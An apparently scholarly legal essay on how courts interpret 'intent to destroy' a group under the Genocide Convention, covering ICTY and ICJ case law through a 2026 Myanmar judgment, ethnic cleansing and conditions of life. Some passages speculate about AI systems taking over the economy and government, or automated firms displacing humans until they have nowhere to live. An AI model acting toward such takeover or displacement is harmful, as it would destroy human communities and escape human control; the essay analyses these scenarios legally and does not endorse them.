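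Jorgić complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he could not have foreseen such a broad interpretation, but in July 2007 the court ruled against him. Part of its reasoning, as Schabas explains in *Fragmentation or Stabilization*, was that Jorgić could not claim to have relied in 1992 on the narrow view taken by the ICTY and the ICJ, because those courts ruled after he committed his crimes. The court decided only that Germany could lawfully convict him, not that the German interpretation of genocide was correct.

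According to Schabas, the difference between genocide and expulsion was seldom disputed at the Rwanda tribunal. Nearly all the early case law on the meaning of "destroy" therefore comes from cases about the war in Bosnia, where killing and expulsion occurred together and judges had to decide what each showed about the other.

### How the ICJ adopted the narrow reading

The ICJ first dealt with the question in *Bosnia v. Serbia* in 2007. Bosnia argued that destroying mosques, churches and libraries was genocide under the conditions-of-life clause. In paragraph 344, the ICJ accepted that the destruction was deliberate but held that it was not one of the acts listed in Article II. In support, it cited the drafters' 1948 decision to exclude cultural genocide, the International Law Commission's 1996 commentary and the *Krstić* trial judgment.

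Lawyers often cite that paragraph as authority for the narrow reading of "intent to destroy", but the ruling concerned acts. Shahabuddeen could have accepted the ruling without changing his mind, since he agreed that blowing up a mosque is not a listed act. The harder question was whether a person who kills people in order to break up their community has the intent required for genocide.

In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), Croatia argued that intent to stop a group from functioning as a unit was enough for genocide. The International Court of Justice disagreed (para. 136). It held that the drafters had limited the Convention to physical or biological destruction, and that even acts that do not physically destroy people, such as causing serious mental harm, are genocide only if the person who commits them intends to destroy the group physically or biologically. The court reconciled the clause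 on transferring children with this reading by noting that taking children can affect a group's capacity to renew itself.

Neither side challenged this when the court heard the case against Myanmar in January 2026. Deen-Racsmány pointed out the following month that the question could have mattered. A UN fact-finding mission had concluded in 2018 that soldiers committed sexual violence partly to weaken the social cohesion of the Rohingya and break down their way of life. The Gambia's lawyers also spoke repeatedly about damage to the group's social fabric, though they seem to have offered it as evidence of an aim to destroy the group physically, not as a different kind of destruction. Deen-Racsmány urged the judges to reconsider the law, since a court may interpret a treaty in a way that neither party has proposed.

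The judges did not take up her suggestion. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) sets out the definition of genocide in paragraphs 284 to 295 of *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). Two days after the judgment, Marko Milanovic published *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. He found that most of the court's discussion restated positions that the ICJ and the criminal tribunals had already taken. In *Kontext als Absicht* (2026), Theilen agrees that the court mostly kept to its earlier interpretation, but thinks it paid more attention to the wider context of the violence. For example, the judges counted sexual violence and attacks on children, which they described as violating the "foundations of the Rohingya group", among the signs of genocidal intent.

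The ICJ and the appeals chamber in Krstić's case thus treat social damage similarly. It can help prove that someone wanted to destroy a group physically or biologically, but an aim to cause social damage is not enough to establish genocidal intent.

### Does the text support the narrow reading?

In the opening words of Article II, "destroy" has no adverb. Serbia's lawyer in *Croatia v. Serbia* defended the narrow reading, in which "destroy" means "physically destroy". He acknowledged that reasonable people could once have disagreed about whether to read "physically" into the text, but argued that the courts had since settled the matter.

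Shahabuddeen relied on the phrase "physical destruction" in the conditions-of-life clause, but this argument is weak because "destroy" also covers biological destruction. His point about the nature of groups is more persuasive, because people say that a family, a regiment or a village has been destroyed when its members are alive but scattered, and Article II refers to destroying a group, not its members.

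The list of acts partly supports the narrow reading. Killing, serious harm, deadly conditions and prevented births all attack people's bodies or their ability to have children, so it would be natural to read the intended destruction as physical or biological too. The child-transfer clause fits this reading less well, because the children survive. The text alone allows both readings, and perhaps slightly favors the wide one.

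This is why the drafting history has mattered so much. In a footnote to paragraph 25 of the Krstić judgment, the appeals chamber quoted the International Law Commission and cited Schabas's book on genocide, which concluded that the history would not support extending the required intent beyond physical destruction. Shahabuddeen replied that the commission had been thinking about cultural genocide. He saw nothing in the records that contradicted his own reading, and thought the text was clear enough to prevail if anything did.

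He overstated how clear the text is. If it were that clear, the judges who disagreed with him would have had much more trouble explaining their view. But the courts also turned to the drafting history too quickly. Deen-Racsmány objects that the commission, the ICTY and the ICJ all relied on it without first examining the ordinary meaning of "destroy" and the purpose of the treaty, as the law of treaties requires. She also cites recent work by Mundorff, Abtahi, Berster and Greenawalt, who argue that the courts misread the history itself.

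### Legality and the two kinds of court

The trial chamber in Krstić's case relied heavily on the principle of legality, which is a good reason for a criminal court to be cautious. People should be able to know in advance what could send them to prison for decades, so criminal judges interpret offences strictly and are slow to extend them to doubtful cases.

The Jorgić case answers this concern less well for acts committed now than for acts committed in 1992. The European Court of Human Rights found that a conviction on the wide reading was compatible with legality, but it relied on the fact that no international judgment had adopted the narrow reading when Jorgić acted. Several have since, including three from the ICJ. If a criminal court suddenly convicted someone on the wide reading for acts committed now, the complaint of unfair surprise would be much stronger than Jorgić's was.

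Disputes between states differ from criminal trials because nobody can be sent to prison. In a separate opinion in *Croatia v. Serbia*, the ICJ judge Giorgio Gaja wrote that criminal tribunals have reasons to define genocide restrictively that don't apply to state responsibility. One is that they can convict the same defendant of other serious crimes that are easier to prove. Building on this, Deen-Racsmány argues that the ICJ took its reading from criminal courts without considering whether it needed to be as cautious, and that the same words could properly have different meanings in criminal trials and cases between states.

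Her criticism of the ICJ's method is sound, but her solution would create a problem. Under the Convention, states must prevent genocide and punish the individuals who commit it. If the definition were different for states and individuals, the ICJ could hold a state responsible for a genocide that none of its officials could be convicted of committing. The court might then have to decide whether the state had also broken its duty to punish people for conduct that was not a crime for individuals. A single definition avoids this, even if judges in The Hague first adopted it for reasons that apply only to criminal trials.

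### What is the Convention for?

In a 1951 advisory opinion, the ICJ said that one purpose of the Convention is to safeguard the very existence of certain human groups. Both sides can accept this, since their disagreement is about what it takes for a group to exist.

In her influential paper *Genocide and Social Death* (2003), the philosopher Claudia Card argued that social death distinguishes genocide from other mass murder. Social death is the loss of the relationships that give people an identity and connect them with earlier and later generations. She took the term from the sociologist Orlando Patterson, who had used it to describe slavery. On her account, survivors of genocide may lose the language, customs and community that gave their lives meaning, and those who are killed often suffer that loss before they die. She considered the phrase "cultural genocide" redundant because, in her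 view, every genocide involves social death.

Card explains well why killing a people seems worse than killing the same number of unrelated strangers, but her account is harder to turn into a legal test. Social death can happen where nobody wants to eliminate a group. In slavery, which was Patterson's subject, slaveholders generally wanted the people they enslaved to go on living and working. Even if social death is what makes genocide so terrible, the states that wrote the treaty might have chosen to punish only some ways of causing it.

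Leora Bilsky and Rachel Klagsbrun defend the older idea more directly in *The Return of Cultural Genocide?* (2018). They look beyond the Convention to the Nuremberg trial and to Jewish organisations' postwar efforts to recover looted books and other cultural property. These organisations were responding to a loss suffered by the whole Jewish people, which a count of the dead could not measure. Bilsky and Klagsbrun think that removing cultural genocide from the law obscured this kind of harm.

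Supporters of the narrow reading can reply that other parts of the law now cover much of this conduct. Officials who suppress a minority in peacetime can be charged with persecution as a crime against humanity. In 2016 the ICC convicted a man of a war crime for attacking religious and historic buildings in Timbuktu. Prosecutors in such cases do not have to prove that the accused intended to destroy a group.

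This reply works better in cases against individuals than in cases against states. When one state sues another under Article IX, the ICJ can decide only whether the state breached the Convention, and cannot find it responsible for persecution instead. Under the narrow definition, a group whose community has been broken up but whose members are mostly alive may therefore have no claim that the court can hear, even if nobody disputes the facts.

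The wide reading also carries a risk, because a government that caused serious mental harm to pupils in order to make them abandon their language and join the majority could be guilty of genocide. Some people would welcome that result, particularly those who want the law to recognise what indigenous children suffered in boarding schools. But it would bring much coercive assimilation into a crime that judges treat as among the gravest. According to EJIL:Talk!'s *Displacement, Destruction, and Restitution* (2026), six of the judges in the Myanmar case, including the genocide scholar Claus Kress, dissented partly because they feared that the majority was confusing the suffering of displaced people with the elements of genocide. They would presumably have objected more strongly to a ruling that made social destruction sufficient.

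On balance, a criminal court should keep to the narrow reading, because the text is uncertain and defendants are entitled to rely on more than twenty years of judgments. The argument for the ICJ to do the same is weaker, since it rests largely on the value of having one definition and on a drafting history that favours the narrow reading without settling the matter. But a change soon seems unlikely, because the 2026 judgment restated the narrow reading. The ICJ may have to address the question properly in South Africa's case against Israel, where Mexico has challenged that reading in its intervention.

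### What "biological" adds

Courts usually mention "physical or biological" destruction together, and since most of their cases involve killing, biological destruction is easy to overlook. At Srebrenica the two overlapped, because killing the husbands also prevented births, but a group can end biologically without any killing.

The word "biological" matters a great deal for AI succession. If people everywhere stopped having children, probably nobody would be left within about 120 years. AI systems might still preserve every language, perform the rituals of every religion and write novels in the style of every nation. Much of human culture would then survive, but the human population would have ended as completely as if someone had killed everyone.

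A peaceful succession in which humans die out through childlessness is nearly the reverse of cultural genocide, where the people survive and their way of life does not. That extinction is biological destruction, so even the strictest courts, which limit genocide to physical and biological destruction, would have to accept that the outcome fits. If such a future is not genocide, the reason must be that no one committed a listed act or that no one intended the group to end.

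The two readings could lead to different conclusions about other kinds of succession. Suppose AI systems take over the economy, the government and most cultural life, while humans remain numerous, well fed and free to have children. Their communities might gradually dissolve because people no longer need one another. On the narrow reading, no group has been destroyed. The judges in Krajišnik's case, who thought a group could be destroyed by cutting the bonds between its members, might have disagreed, though they would still have required a listed act and an intent to destroy.

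Absorption could make the narrow reading, which critics usually attack for protecting too little, the more protective of the two. Suppose that all the members of a small nation move their minds into computers, leave no living bodies behind, and keep their language, religion and friendships. If a group consists mainly of its bonds and traditions, as on the wide reading, it has arguably survived, and its defenders have weaker grounds for complaint. If it consists of living human beings who can have children, as on the narrow reading, it has been destroyed.

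## When is driving a group from its home genocide?

Ethnic cleansing is the common name for the forced removal of a group from a territory, but no treaty defines the term. In 1993 UN experts investigating the war in the former Yugoslavia described it as making an area ethnically homogeneous by using force or intimidation to remove people of other groups. On the narrow reading of "destroy", this is not genocide by itself, because the people who leave go on living and having children somewhere else. But expulsions usually involve killing, rape and arson, so judges often have to decide whether the perpetrators meant to remove the group or to destroy it. In November 2026 the ICJ split nine to six over that question in the case against Myanmar.

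### The rejected Syrian amendment

On 23 October 1948, Syria asked the Sixth Committee to add to the list of genocidal acts measures that force members of a group to abandon their homes to escape the threat of ill-treatment. The Syrian delegate, Tarazi, said the Second World War had left an acute problem of refugees and displaced persons. According to the United Nations minutes, he considered forcing people from their homes far more serious than ill-treating them.

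Yugoslavia's delegate, Bartoš, supported him with an example. The Nazis had dispersed the Slav majority in one part of Yugoslavia to establish a German majority there, and Bartoš thought this amounted to deliberately destroying a group. He also wanted to drop the reference to ill-treatment, so that any forced abandonment of homes would count as genocide.

Most of the other speakers disagreed. The Indian delegate said that people who flee the threat of ill-treatment have not been threatened with genocide. The British delegate called the problem serious but wanted the committee on human rights to deal with it. Maktos, the American, objected that the amendment strayed too far from the original concept of genocide. His claim is historically doubtful, because Lemkin's concept had included expulsion followed by colonisation. Morozov argued that the expulsions under Hitler were a consequence of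 genocide, so the treaty would punish them anyway, but he overlooked governments that expel a population without wanting to destroy it.

The committee rejected the amendment, with 29 states against it and eight abstaining. Like the vote on cultural genocide two days later, this vote concerned the list of acts and did not directly settle what "destroy" means. But in this debate some delegates also addressed the meaning. The Cuban delegate said that genocide was essentially the destruction of a human group and that the amendment did not fit that description. Egypt's delegate abstained because the act Syria described created displaced persons and did not destroy groups. The debate is therefore fairly good evidence that the drafters did not regard removing a group as destroying it.

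### How courts separate removal from destruction

The ICTY distinguished expulsion from genocide most clearly in the case of Milomir Stakić, a doctor who led the Bosnian Serb authorities in Prijedor, in north-western Bosnia, in 1992. The authorities ran detention camps, and their forces killed many Muslims and Croats and drove out most of the others. In July 2003 the trial chamber convicted Stakić of extermination, murder and persecution but acquitted him of genocide. It distinguished the physical destruction of a group from its "mere dissolution", and held that expelling a group, or part of one, is not enough for genocide. A group dissolved in this sense no longer exists as a community in a particular place, but its members are alive and may form a community elsewhere.

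The judges inferred the authorities' intent by comparing what the authorities did with what they could have done. Some 23,000 people passed through the camp at Trnopolje and other settlements, while the killings in the whole municipality probably did not exceed 3,000. The judges reasoned that the authorities had the means to kill all the Muslims if that had been their aim. This is good evidence that the authorities did not intend to kill everyone, but weaker evidence that they did not intend to destroy the group in part. Perpetrators may also hold back for other reasons. The appeals chamber thought the army had spared women and children at Srebrenica because their deaths would have been harder to hide.

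The ICJ adopted the distinction in *Bosnia v. Serbia* in 2007. The court held in paragraph 190 (quoted in the online encyclopedia article *Bosnian genocide case*) that neither a policy of making an area ethnically homogeneous nor the operations that carry it out are genocide as such. It said that displacing a group by force "is not necessarily equivalent to destruction of that group", and that destruction is not "an automatic consequence" of displacement.

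According to the court, an expulsion can itself be a listed act if, for example, the perpetrators deliberately impose conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically. It can also be evidence that people who committed other listed acts intended to destroy the group.

In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015) the ICJ found that Serb forces had killed and seriously harmed many Croats, but it did not find genocide, because the evidence indicated that the forces aimed to drive the Croats out. *When Ethnic Cleansing is not Genocide*, an article on that judgment, calls the Convention's omission of ethnic cleansing a significant gap, which the court refused to address.

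Other law covers some of this gap. The Fourth Geneva Convention bans the deportation of civilians, and the ICC's statute makes deportation and forcible transfer a crime against humanity and in some circumstances a war crime, as Khaled Elmahmoud explains in EJIL:Talk!. An individual who expels a population can therefore go to prison for it, even if the ICJ never holds a state responsible.

### What makes displacement forcible

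Displacement is forcible when people have no genuine choice about leaving. The leading case concerns Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison at Foča where Serb forces held Muslim men. Some prisoners had wanted to join exchanges that took them out of the area, and the trial chamber thought they had chosen freely. In September 2003 the ICTY appeals chamber disagreed, holding that displacement is unlawful when people have no genuine choice, and that a person's stated consent does not count if the circumstances have made it worthless.

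Coercion need not involve violence. Under the ICC's official guide to its crimes, "forcibly" covers threats, duress, detention, psychological oppression and the abuse of power, as well as taking advantage of a coercive environment. The guide explains the word the same way in the child-transfer clause. According to Case Matrix Network, evidence of psychological oppression can include general discriminatory threats, segregating people, restricting their movement, destroying their religious institutions, and making them wear certain clothes or pledge loyalty to the displacing forces.

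Suppose nobody threatens a family, but the authorities make its members wear armbands and forbid them to leave their village without a permit. The authorities also burn the family's mosque, and a militia kills people two valleys away. When a bus arrives to take people across the border, the family gladly queues for it. A court would treat this as forcible displacement because the family had no real option to stay.

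Now suppose the village's only mine closes and the family moves to the city for work. They may feel they had just as little choice, but nobody coerced them. The test of genuine choice therefore considers the source of the pressure as well as its strength. A move counts as coerced only if someone created the pressure or deliberately exploited it.

In Stakić's appeal in 2006, the judges accepted that humanitarian reasons can justify an evacuation, but not when the accused's own unlawful conduct caused the humanitarian crisis.

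Coercion can be hard to prove when no soldiers are involved. In the debate on the Syrian amendment, Maktos mentioned American claims against Turkey, fifty of which were based on the forced abandonment of homes. An American judge rejected all fifty because he saw no evidence of compulsion.

### Serious bodily or mental harm

Expulsion isn't a listed act, so a court can treat it as part of a genocide only if it falls under one of the listed acts. The most likely is Article II(b), causing serious bodily or mental harm to members of the group.

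When the Sixth Committee discussed the clause in October 1948, the British delegate, Fitzmaurice, wanted it to cover only "grievous bodily harm". According to the United Nations minutes, he did not think the list should include acts that were unimportant in themselves and unlikely to lead to a group's physical destruction. The final text was broader than he wanted. It included mental harm, but required the harm to be serious.

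International courts have defined "serious" harm in two ways, the first by its effect on the victim. In 2001 the trial chamber in Krstić's case held that the harm need not be permanent, but that it must go beyond temporary unhappiness, embarrassment or humiliation and leave the victim with a grave and long-term disadvantage in leading a normal life. Torture, rape and surviving a mass execution can all qualify. The United States has a much stricter definition of mental harm, which the international courts have not followed. When it ratified the Convention in 1988, it declared that mental harm means permanent damage to the mental faculties through drugs, torture or similar techniques.

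The second requirement, which the ICJ set out in *Croatia v. Serbia*, is that the harm must be such as to contribute to the group's physical or biological destruction. This is close to what Fitzmaurice had wanted. It keeps ordinary cruelty out of genocide law, but it is awkward to apply to mental harm. Grief and fear rarely kill people or stop them from having children, so a court needs to explain how the suffering of individuals helps to end the group.

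The Srebrenica cases established that forcible displacement can cause serious mental harm, depending on how it happens. Judges in several trials accepted that the women whom the army drove out of Srebrenica had suffered such harm. The army had separated them from their husbands and sons, most of whom it then killed, and the women waited years for news. The judges in Tolimir's 2015 appeal did not accept this for the people bused out of Žepa, a nearby enclave where no such massacre took place, because the evidence did not show lasting harm of the same kind. The people of both enclaves had lost their homes, so the different findings depended mainly on the circumstances of the displacement.

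### The 2017 operations in Myanmar

Most of the Rohingya in Myanmar lived in northern Rakhine State, near the border with Bangladesh. The government restricted their citizenship, marriages and births. In 2016 and 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked police and army posts. The security forces responded in August 2017 with what the government called "clearance operations". Human Rights Watch describes massacres, rape and arson across the area.

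The ICJ found that at least 10,000 people had died. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, reports that more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh and that Myanmar's forces destroyed all or part of about 392 villages. The court also credited evidence that 1,834 women and girls had been raped, Klasfeld (2026) reports in *The Rewind*. Milanovic writes in EJIL:Talk! that most of the victims were already in the army's power when it attacked them, so Myanmar could not plausibly explain the deaths as a by-product of fighting.

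deHahn (2026), in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*, goes through the findings act by act. The court held that the security forces had committed three of the listed acts: killing, causing serious harm and imposing measures to prevent births. It did not find enough proof for a fourth, destructive conditions of life.

The court also found, again by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks. By 11 to four, it held that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible. It rejected The Gambia's claim of direct and public incitement by 14 to one, although it had used anti-Rohingya hate speech as evidence of intent. A spokeswoman for Myanmar's president called the ruling unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026).

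In paragraphs 325 to 328 the court repeated that displacing people by force is not in itself an act of genocide, but held that the circumstances can cause harm serious enough to fall under Article II(b). Elmahmoud's summary of the passage says these circumstances include separation from family, the loss of relatives, the destruction of homes, the conditions of the flight and a long inability to return. The court relied on the later Srebrenica judgments, including those in the Popović and Tolimir cases.

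The six dissenting judges doubted that the evidence showed severe enough harm, and one of them, Georg Nolte, repeated the objection in a separate opinion. Their doubt has some force, because separation, burned homes and years in a camp are typical of violent mass expulsions. If these are enough, most large expulsions will include a listed act, and intent will be almost the only thing that distinguishes them from genocide. The objection mattered less in Myanmar, because the security forces had also killed thousands of people.

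### How the court inferred intent

The Gambia could not produce an order from the Myanmar army to destroy the Rohingya, so the court had to infer the intent. It required "fully conclusive" evidence, a standard that Milanovic considers practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the ICJ could rely on criminal judgments from the ICTY, but for Myanmar it had mainly the work of two UN bodies, a fact-finding mission and the IIMM. The mission had asked only whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that crimes had occurred, so the court treated its findings with some caution. The IIMM had applied the criminal standard, and the judges gave considerable weight to its 40 witness statements and its analytical reports.

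The International Court of Justice grouped its reasons for inferring intent under four headings. The first was the general context, which included discriminatory laws, hate speech that portrayed the Rohingya as subhuman, and earlier military operations against them. Under this heading the court also considered the forcible displacement of the Rohingya (paras. 407–409) as one of the wrongful acts that the judgment's table of contents describes as "systematically directed against the group".

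The second heading was selective targeting. The forces burned Rohingya villages but left other communities in the same places untouched, and the government then resettled non-Rohingya people on the land. The third was sexual violence and attacks on children. The fourth was how large and systematic the operations were. According to deHahn, the court found that the security forces had killed 1.2 per cent of the Rohingya in the country.

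Some of this evidence fits expulsion at least as well as destruction. A government that burns a minority's villages and settles other people there wants the minority's land, and it can get the land without destroying the group. A share of 1.2 per cent is also small compared with Srebrenica, where the army killed about a fifth of the community. The strongest evidence of an intent to destroy is how the forces treated people who were already leaving. The court found that the forces "systematically shot at Rohingya as they were fleeing" the operations, and that many were killed, raped or otherwise attacked on the way to Bangladesh. An army that only wants people to leave has little reason to shoot them as they go, though it might do so to keep them from ever coming back.

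### The "only reasonable inference" test

Many lawyers took this test to mean that proof of another aim, such as expulsion, defeats a charge of genocide. The ICJ rejected that view in paragraphs 438 to 468. Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but it can exist alongside other aims.

A general who wants a region for his own people might plan to kill enough of the minority that it can never recover, and to drive the survivors over the border. He intends both to expel the group and to destroy it, and the first aim doesn't excuse the second. Milanovic thinks the court was right about this and is astonished that there had been so much confusion.

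An army can intend both to expel a group and to destroy it, so showing that it wanted expulsion does not by itself disprove genocide. But judges must still ask whether the aim of expulsion alone could reasonably explain everything the army did. If it could, they cannot infer genocidal intent. Klamberg therefore wants courts to ask whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes an intent to destroy.

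Myanmar said it had been fighting terrorists. The court accepted that the Rohingya armed group had attacked Myanmar's posts, but decided that much of what Myanmar's forces did made no sense as a campaign against insurgents. It was "fully convinced" that the forces had acted with intent to destroy a substantial part of Myanmar's Rohingya population.

### The dissent

*Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), which Milanovic wrote for EJIL: Talk! on the day of the judgment, lists the six judges who dissented jointly: Vice-President Julia Sebutinde, Judges Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin and Georg Nolte, and Claus Kress, the judge Myanmar had appointed for the case. They included the judges who had sat on the earlier Bosnian or Croatian cases.

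The six had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations of human rights. But in paragraph 94 of their opinion, they argued that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for the operations, so an intent to destroy was not the only one. They accepted that a perpetrator can have more than one intent, and Klamberg stresses that all the judges agreed on this. They also argued that the UN bodies' evidence would not prove genocidal intent even if every fact in it were true.

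The dissenters have a reasonable case based on the numbers. The army killed thousands of Rohingya, but its attacks drove more than 700,000 to Bangladesh. The judges in Stakić's case inferred from similar facts that the authorities had wanted to expel people rather than kill them. Collective punishment could explain some of the violence that a goal of expulsion does not, since soldiers who want revenge for attacks on their posts may shoot even at fleeing civilians.

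The dissenters' explanations seem less convincing for the attacks on small children. Witnesses described soldiers who took infants from their mothers' laps and threw them into a river. The soldiers might have done this to spread terror, because parents who hear of such acts will flee. But the court found it hard to explain the targeting of children on any basis other than their membership of the group, and its view is easier to accept when the killings form a pattern across many villages. Careful judges could differ on whether the killings prove beyond reasonable doubt an aim to destroy the group, and because the arguments on both sides are about equally good, the word "only" in the test is harder to satisfy.

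### Does the judgment blur the categories?

In *Gambia v. Myanmar*, Cohen and Shany (2026) argue that the ICJ's new approach makes it hard to distinguish ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity and genocide. They doubt that blurring these categories will strengthen the Convention's protection. The joint dissent made a similar charge and, as Milanovic reports it, accused the majority of following the earlier judgments only superficially at times.

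The lawyer David Allen Green defends the judgment in *Genocide, in all the circumstances*, arguing that the findings ruled out any explanation short of genocide. In his view, neither counter-terrorism nor even a policy of expulsion would explain the killing of people in flight or the systematic replacement of Rohingya villages. His point about counter-terrorism is well supported, but he is only half right about expulsion, because a policy of expulsion would be expected to replace a minority's villages with army bases and new settlers.

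The genocide scholar Melanie O'Brien welcomes the judgment for a different reason. In *Sexual and Gender-Based Violence in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), she writes that the court treated sexual violence, attacks on the Rohingya's ability to have children and long-standing discrimination as part of how a group is destroyed. She thinks this brings the court closer to feminist scholars who have long understood the destruction of a group as a gendered process. Her praise partly supports the critics, because a court that counts a long process of abuse as destruction will find destruction in more expulsions than a court that looks mainly for deaths.

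Milanovic writes in EJIL:Talk! that the court kept the definition of genocidal intent, apart from "a bit of interpretative loosening", and kept its strict test for inferring it. But he considers its assessment of the evidence substantially more flexible than before. He therefore thinks the dissenters' criticism partly describes what the court did, but he regards the majority's approach as legitimate on the whole. He leaves open whether the Bosnian and Croatian cases would have been decided differently under the same approach.

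The ICTY treated what happened to the Muslims of Prijedor as the dissolution of a group, but the ICJ might now treat it as destruction. About 49,000 Muslims lived there before the war, so 3,000 deaths would be about 6 per cent of them, compared with 1.2 per cent in Myanmar. The comparison is rough, because one figure concerns a municipality and the other a whole country, and not all the dead in Prijedor were Muslims. But the authorities in Prijedor also ran camps, destroyed mosques and drove out most of the survivors.

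Cohen and Shany's charge is strongest when it concerns the ICJ's use of displacement. The court used the suffering caused by expulsion to help establish a listed act, then used the expulsion itself to help establish the intent behind the acts. If a future court did the same in a case with few killings, it could find genocide on facts that the drafters of 1948 deliberately left out. The ICJ did not go that far. It had thousands of killings to rely on, and it refused to find that conditions of life had been proved. For that reason, Elmahmoud considers its treatment of the listed acts less far-reaching than its emphasis on displacement might suggest.

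Courts could distinguish genocide from expulsion by requiring some evidence that an aim of expulsion does not explain, such as shooting at people who are already leaving or preventing a group from having children wherever it goes. Burned houses and new settlers would not meet this requirement, even in large numbers, because an aim of expulsion also explains them.

### Displacement with nowhere to go

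The law can distinguish expulsion from destruction because people expelled from one place can usually live in another. The ICJ ordered Myanmar to allow the displaced Rohingya to return safely, voluntarily and with dignity. That remedy makes sense only because the Rohingya still exist as a group and have a homeland to return to.

AI could displace people without leaving them anywhere to go. Suppose automated companies buy up the farmland, water and electricity in one region, and the inhabitants can no longer afford to live there. If they can move to the next region, the group is much like other displaced groups, and on the narrow reading nobody has destroyed it. But if the same thing is happening in every region, they will eventually run out of places where they can feed themselves. In 2007 the ICJ wrote only that displacement is "not necessarily" equivalent to destruction, and displacement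 from every region would be the exception.

In 1904 German troops drove the Herero people of what is now Namibia into a desert and cut them off from water, and many thousands died. The troops had moved the Herero off their land, but they clearly did not expect them to survive in the desert.

The lack of a refuge would also weaken the explanation that the dissenters found reasonable in Myanmar's case. Someone who deliberately drives a group from the last place where it can survive cannot plausibly claim that he only wanted it to live somewhere else. But the companies in the example need not want the inhabitants to leave. They want the land and power, and would buy them just as readily if nobody lived there.

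The test of genuine choice is similarly hard to apply. People who sell their farms because they can't pay for food have little real choice, but the same is true of a family that relied on a now-closed mine. A court could call the farmers' displacement forcible if someone had deliberately caused the shortage or used it to push them out. If high prices resulted only from many separate purchases, it would be hard to say who had coerced them.

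## Can conditions of life destroy a group without killing?

In 1904, German troops drove Herero people into the desert, where many died of thirst. Article II(c), the conditions-of-life clause, covers this way of destroying a group. The act consists of deliberately inflicting conditions calculated to destroy the group physically.

The ICTY never upheld a genocide conviction under the clause, and the ICJ rejected claims based on it by Bosnia in 2007, Croatia in 2015 and The Gambia in 2026. Those cases failed for different reasons, because almost every word of the clause adds a requirement.

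### "Conditions of life"

The UN Secretariat's 1947 draft described conditions likely to weaken or kill people through excessive work or a lack of proper housing, clothing, food, hygiene and medical care. The Rwanda tribunal built on this idea in 1998, when the trial chamber in Akayesu's case explained that the clause covers methods by which the perpetrator "does not immediately kill the members of the group" but ultimately seeks their physical destruction. Its examples were a subsistence diet, systematic expulsion from homes, and cutting essential medical services below the minimum.

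A year later, the chamber that tried Clément Kayishema, who had governed the Rwandan prefecture of Kibuye, adopted the Secretariat's phrase "slow death". According to Case Matrix Network, the chamber added rape to the examples but counted any of them only if they would lead to the group's destruction in whole or in part.

The 1947 draft also listed a separate act of depriving people of their livelihood by confiscating their property, restricting their work, or denying them housing and supplies available to other inhabitants. The final treaty omits this act, so taking away a group's livelihood is a listed act only if the loss is severe enough to threaten the group's survival.

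Kayishema's case also shows that the conditions must last. In April 1994 thousands of Tutsi took refuge in a church and a stadium in Kibuye town, without adequate food, water or sanitation, and attackers then killed most of them. The judges convicted Kayishema of genocide for the killings but refused to apply the conditions-of-life clause to the deprivation that came before them. The attackers had meant to kill these people soon, and the judges thought the deprivation was too short and too limited in scale to destroy the group.

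In Tolimir's case, in April 2015, the ICTY appeals chamber ruled for the first time on the kinds of act the clause covers. The trial chamber had found that the execution of the men of Srebrenica, the removal of the women and children from Srebrenica and Žepa, and the destruction of mosques together amounted to destructive conditions of life. The appeals chamber overturned this finding. *Conditions of life calculated to bring about physical destruction*, a page by the IRMCT, which took over the two UN tribunals' remaining work, reproduces the main passages.

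The appeal judges held that killings fall under a separate clause and cannot also count as conditions of life. They also excluded the destruction of the mosques because it was an attack on culture, although Tolimir had not raised that point. That left the removal of the women and children, which is not genocidal by itself. The judges wrote that acts under the clause typically involve the "withholding or taking away of the basic necessities of life" over an extended period. The women and children had lost their homes and many of their relatives, but they reached territory where they could get food and shelter. The judges upheld Tolimir's life sentence because they had upheld other genocide findings against him.

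The rule about killings prevents double counting, but it can be hard to apply. If a shell hits a bakery, a court can count the dead bakers under Article II(a) and the loss of bread under Article II(c). But suppose a militia shoots the only three doctors in a district, and over the next year 200 people die of infections that the doctors could have treated. The lack of care is an effect of the killings, so the reasoning in Tolimir's case seems to exclude it from Article II(c). That would be strange, because Article II(c) would apply if the militia had caused the same 200 deaths by locking the doctors up.

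### "Inflicting"

The law requires that somebody inflict the conditions. A drought alone does not meet this requirement, but a government that blocks relief convoys during one may.

Courts accept that a person can inflict conditions of life by failing to act. The Tolimir trial chamber listed failure to provide adequate medical care among such conditions, and the Kayishema chamber included withholding accommodation. But judges usually have in mind someone who already controls the victims or their supplies. The trial chamber in the case of the Rwandan mayor Ignace Bagilishema gave the example of imprisoning many people and then withholding the necessities of life, in a passage on the related crime of extermination that Case Matrix Network reproduces. The jailer has made the prisoners dependent on him, so failing to feed them is hardly different from taking their food away.

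Without that control, the answer is less certain. Suppose a landslide cuts off a valley where 8,000 members of a minority live. The government could clear the road but keeps its machines in their depot because it wants the minority to starve. A court would probably find that the government is inflicting the conditions, since it controls the road and is responsible for the people who depend on it. Now suppose a neighbouring country has helicopters that could deliver food but keeps them on the ground for the same reason. Its conduct is shameful, but it does not seem to be "inflicting" the conditions, because it did not create the danger and has no general duty to feed another country's citizens.

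The crucial question is therefore whether the accused had a duty to supply the necessities or controlled access to them. Other bodies of law often impose that duty. The Fourth Geneva Convention, for example, requires an occupying power to ensure food and medical supplies for the population as far as its means allow. International judgments give much less guidance on private companies, which may control a region's food or water without a comparable duty to its inhabitants.

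### "On the group"

The trial chamber in the case of Radoslav Brđanin, a Bosnian Serb political leader, stressed in 2004 that the people who suffer the conditions must belong to a protected group. It is less clear how many of them must suffer. The Convention requires that the conditions be inflicted "on the group", but the Elements of Crimes, the official guide that the ICC's member states adopted for the crimes the court tries, requires only that they be inflicted on "one or more persons".

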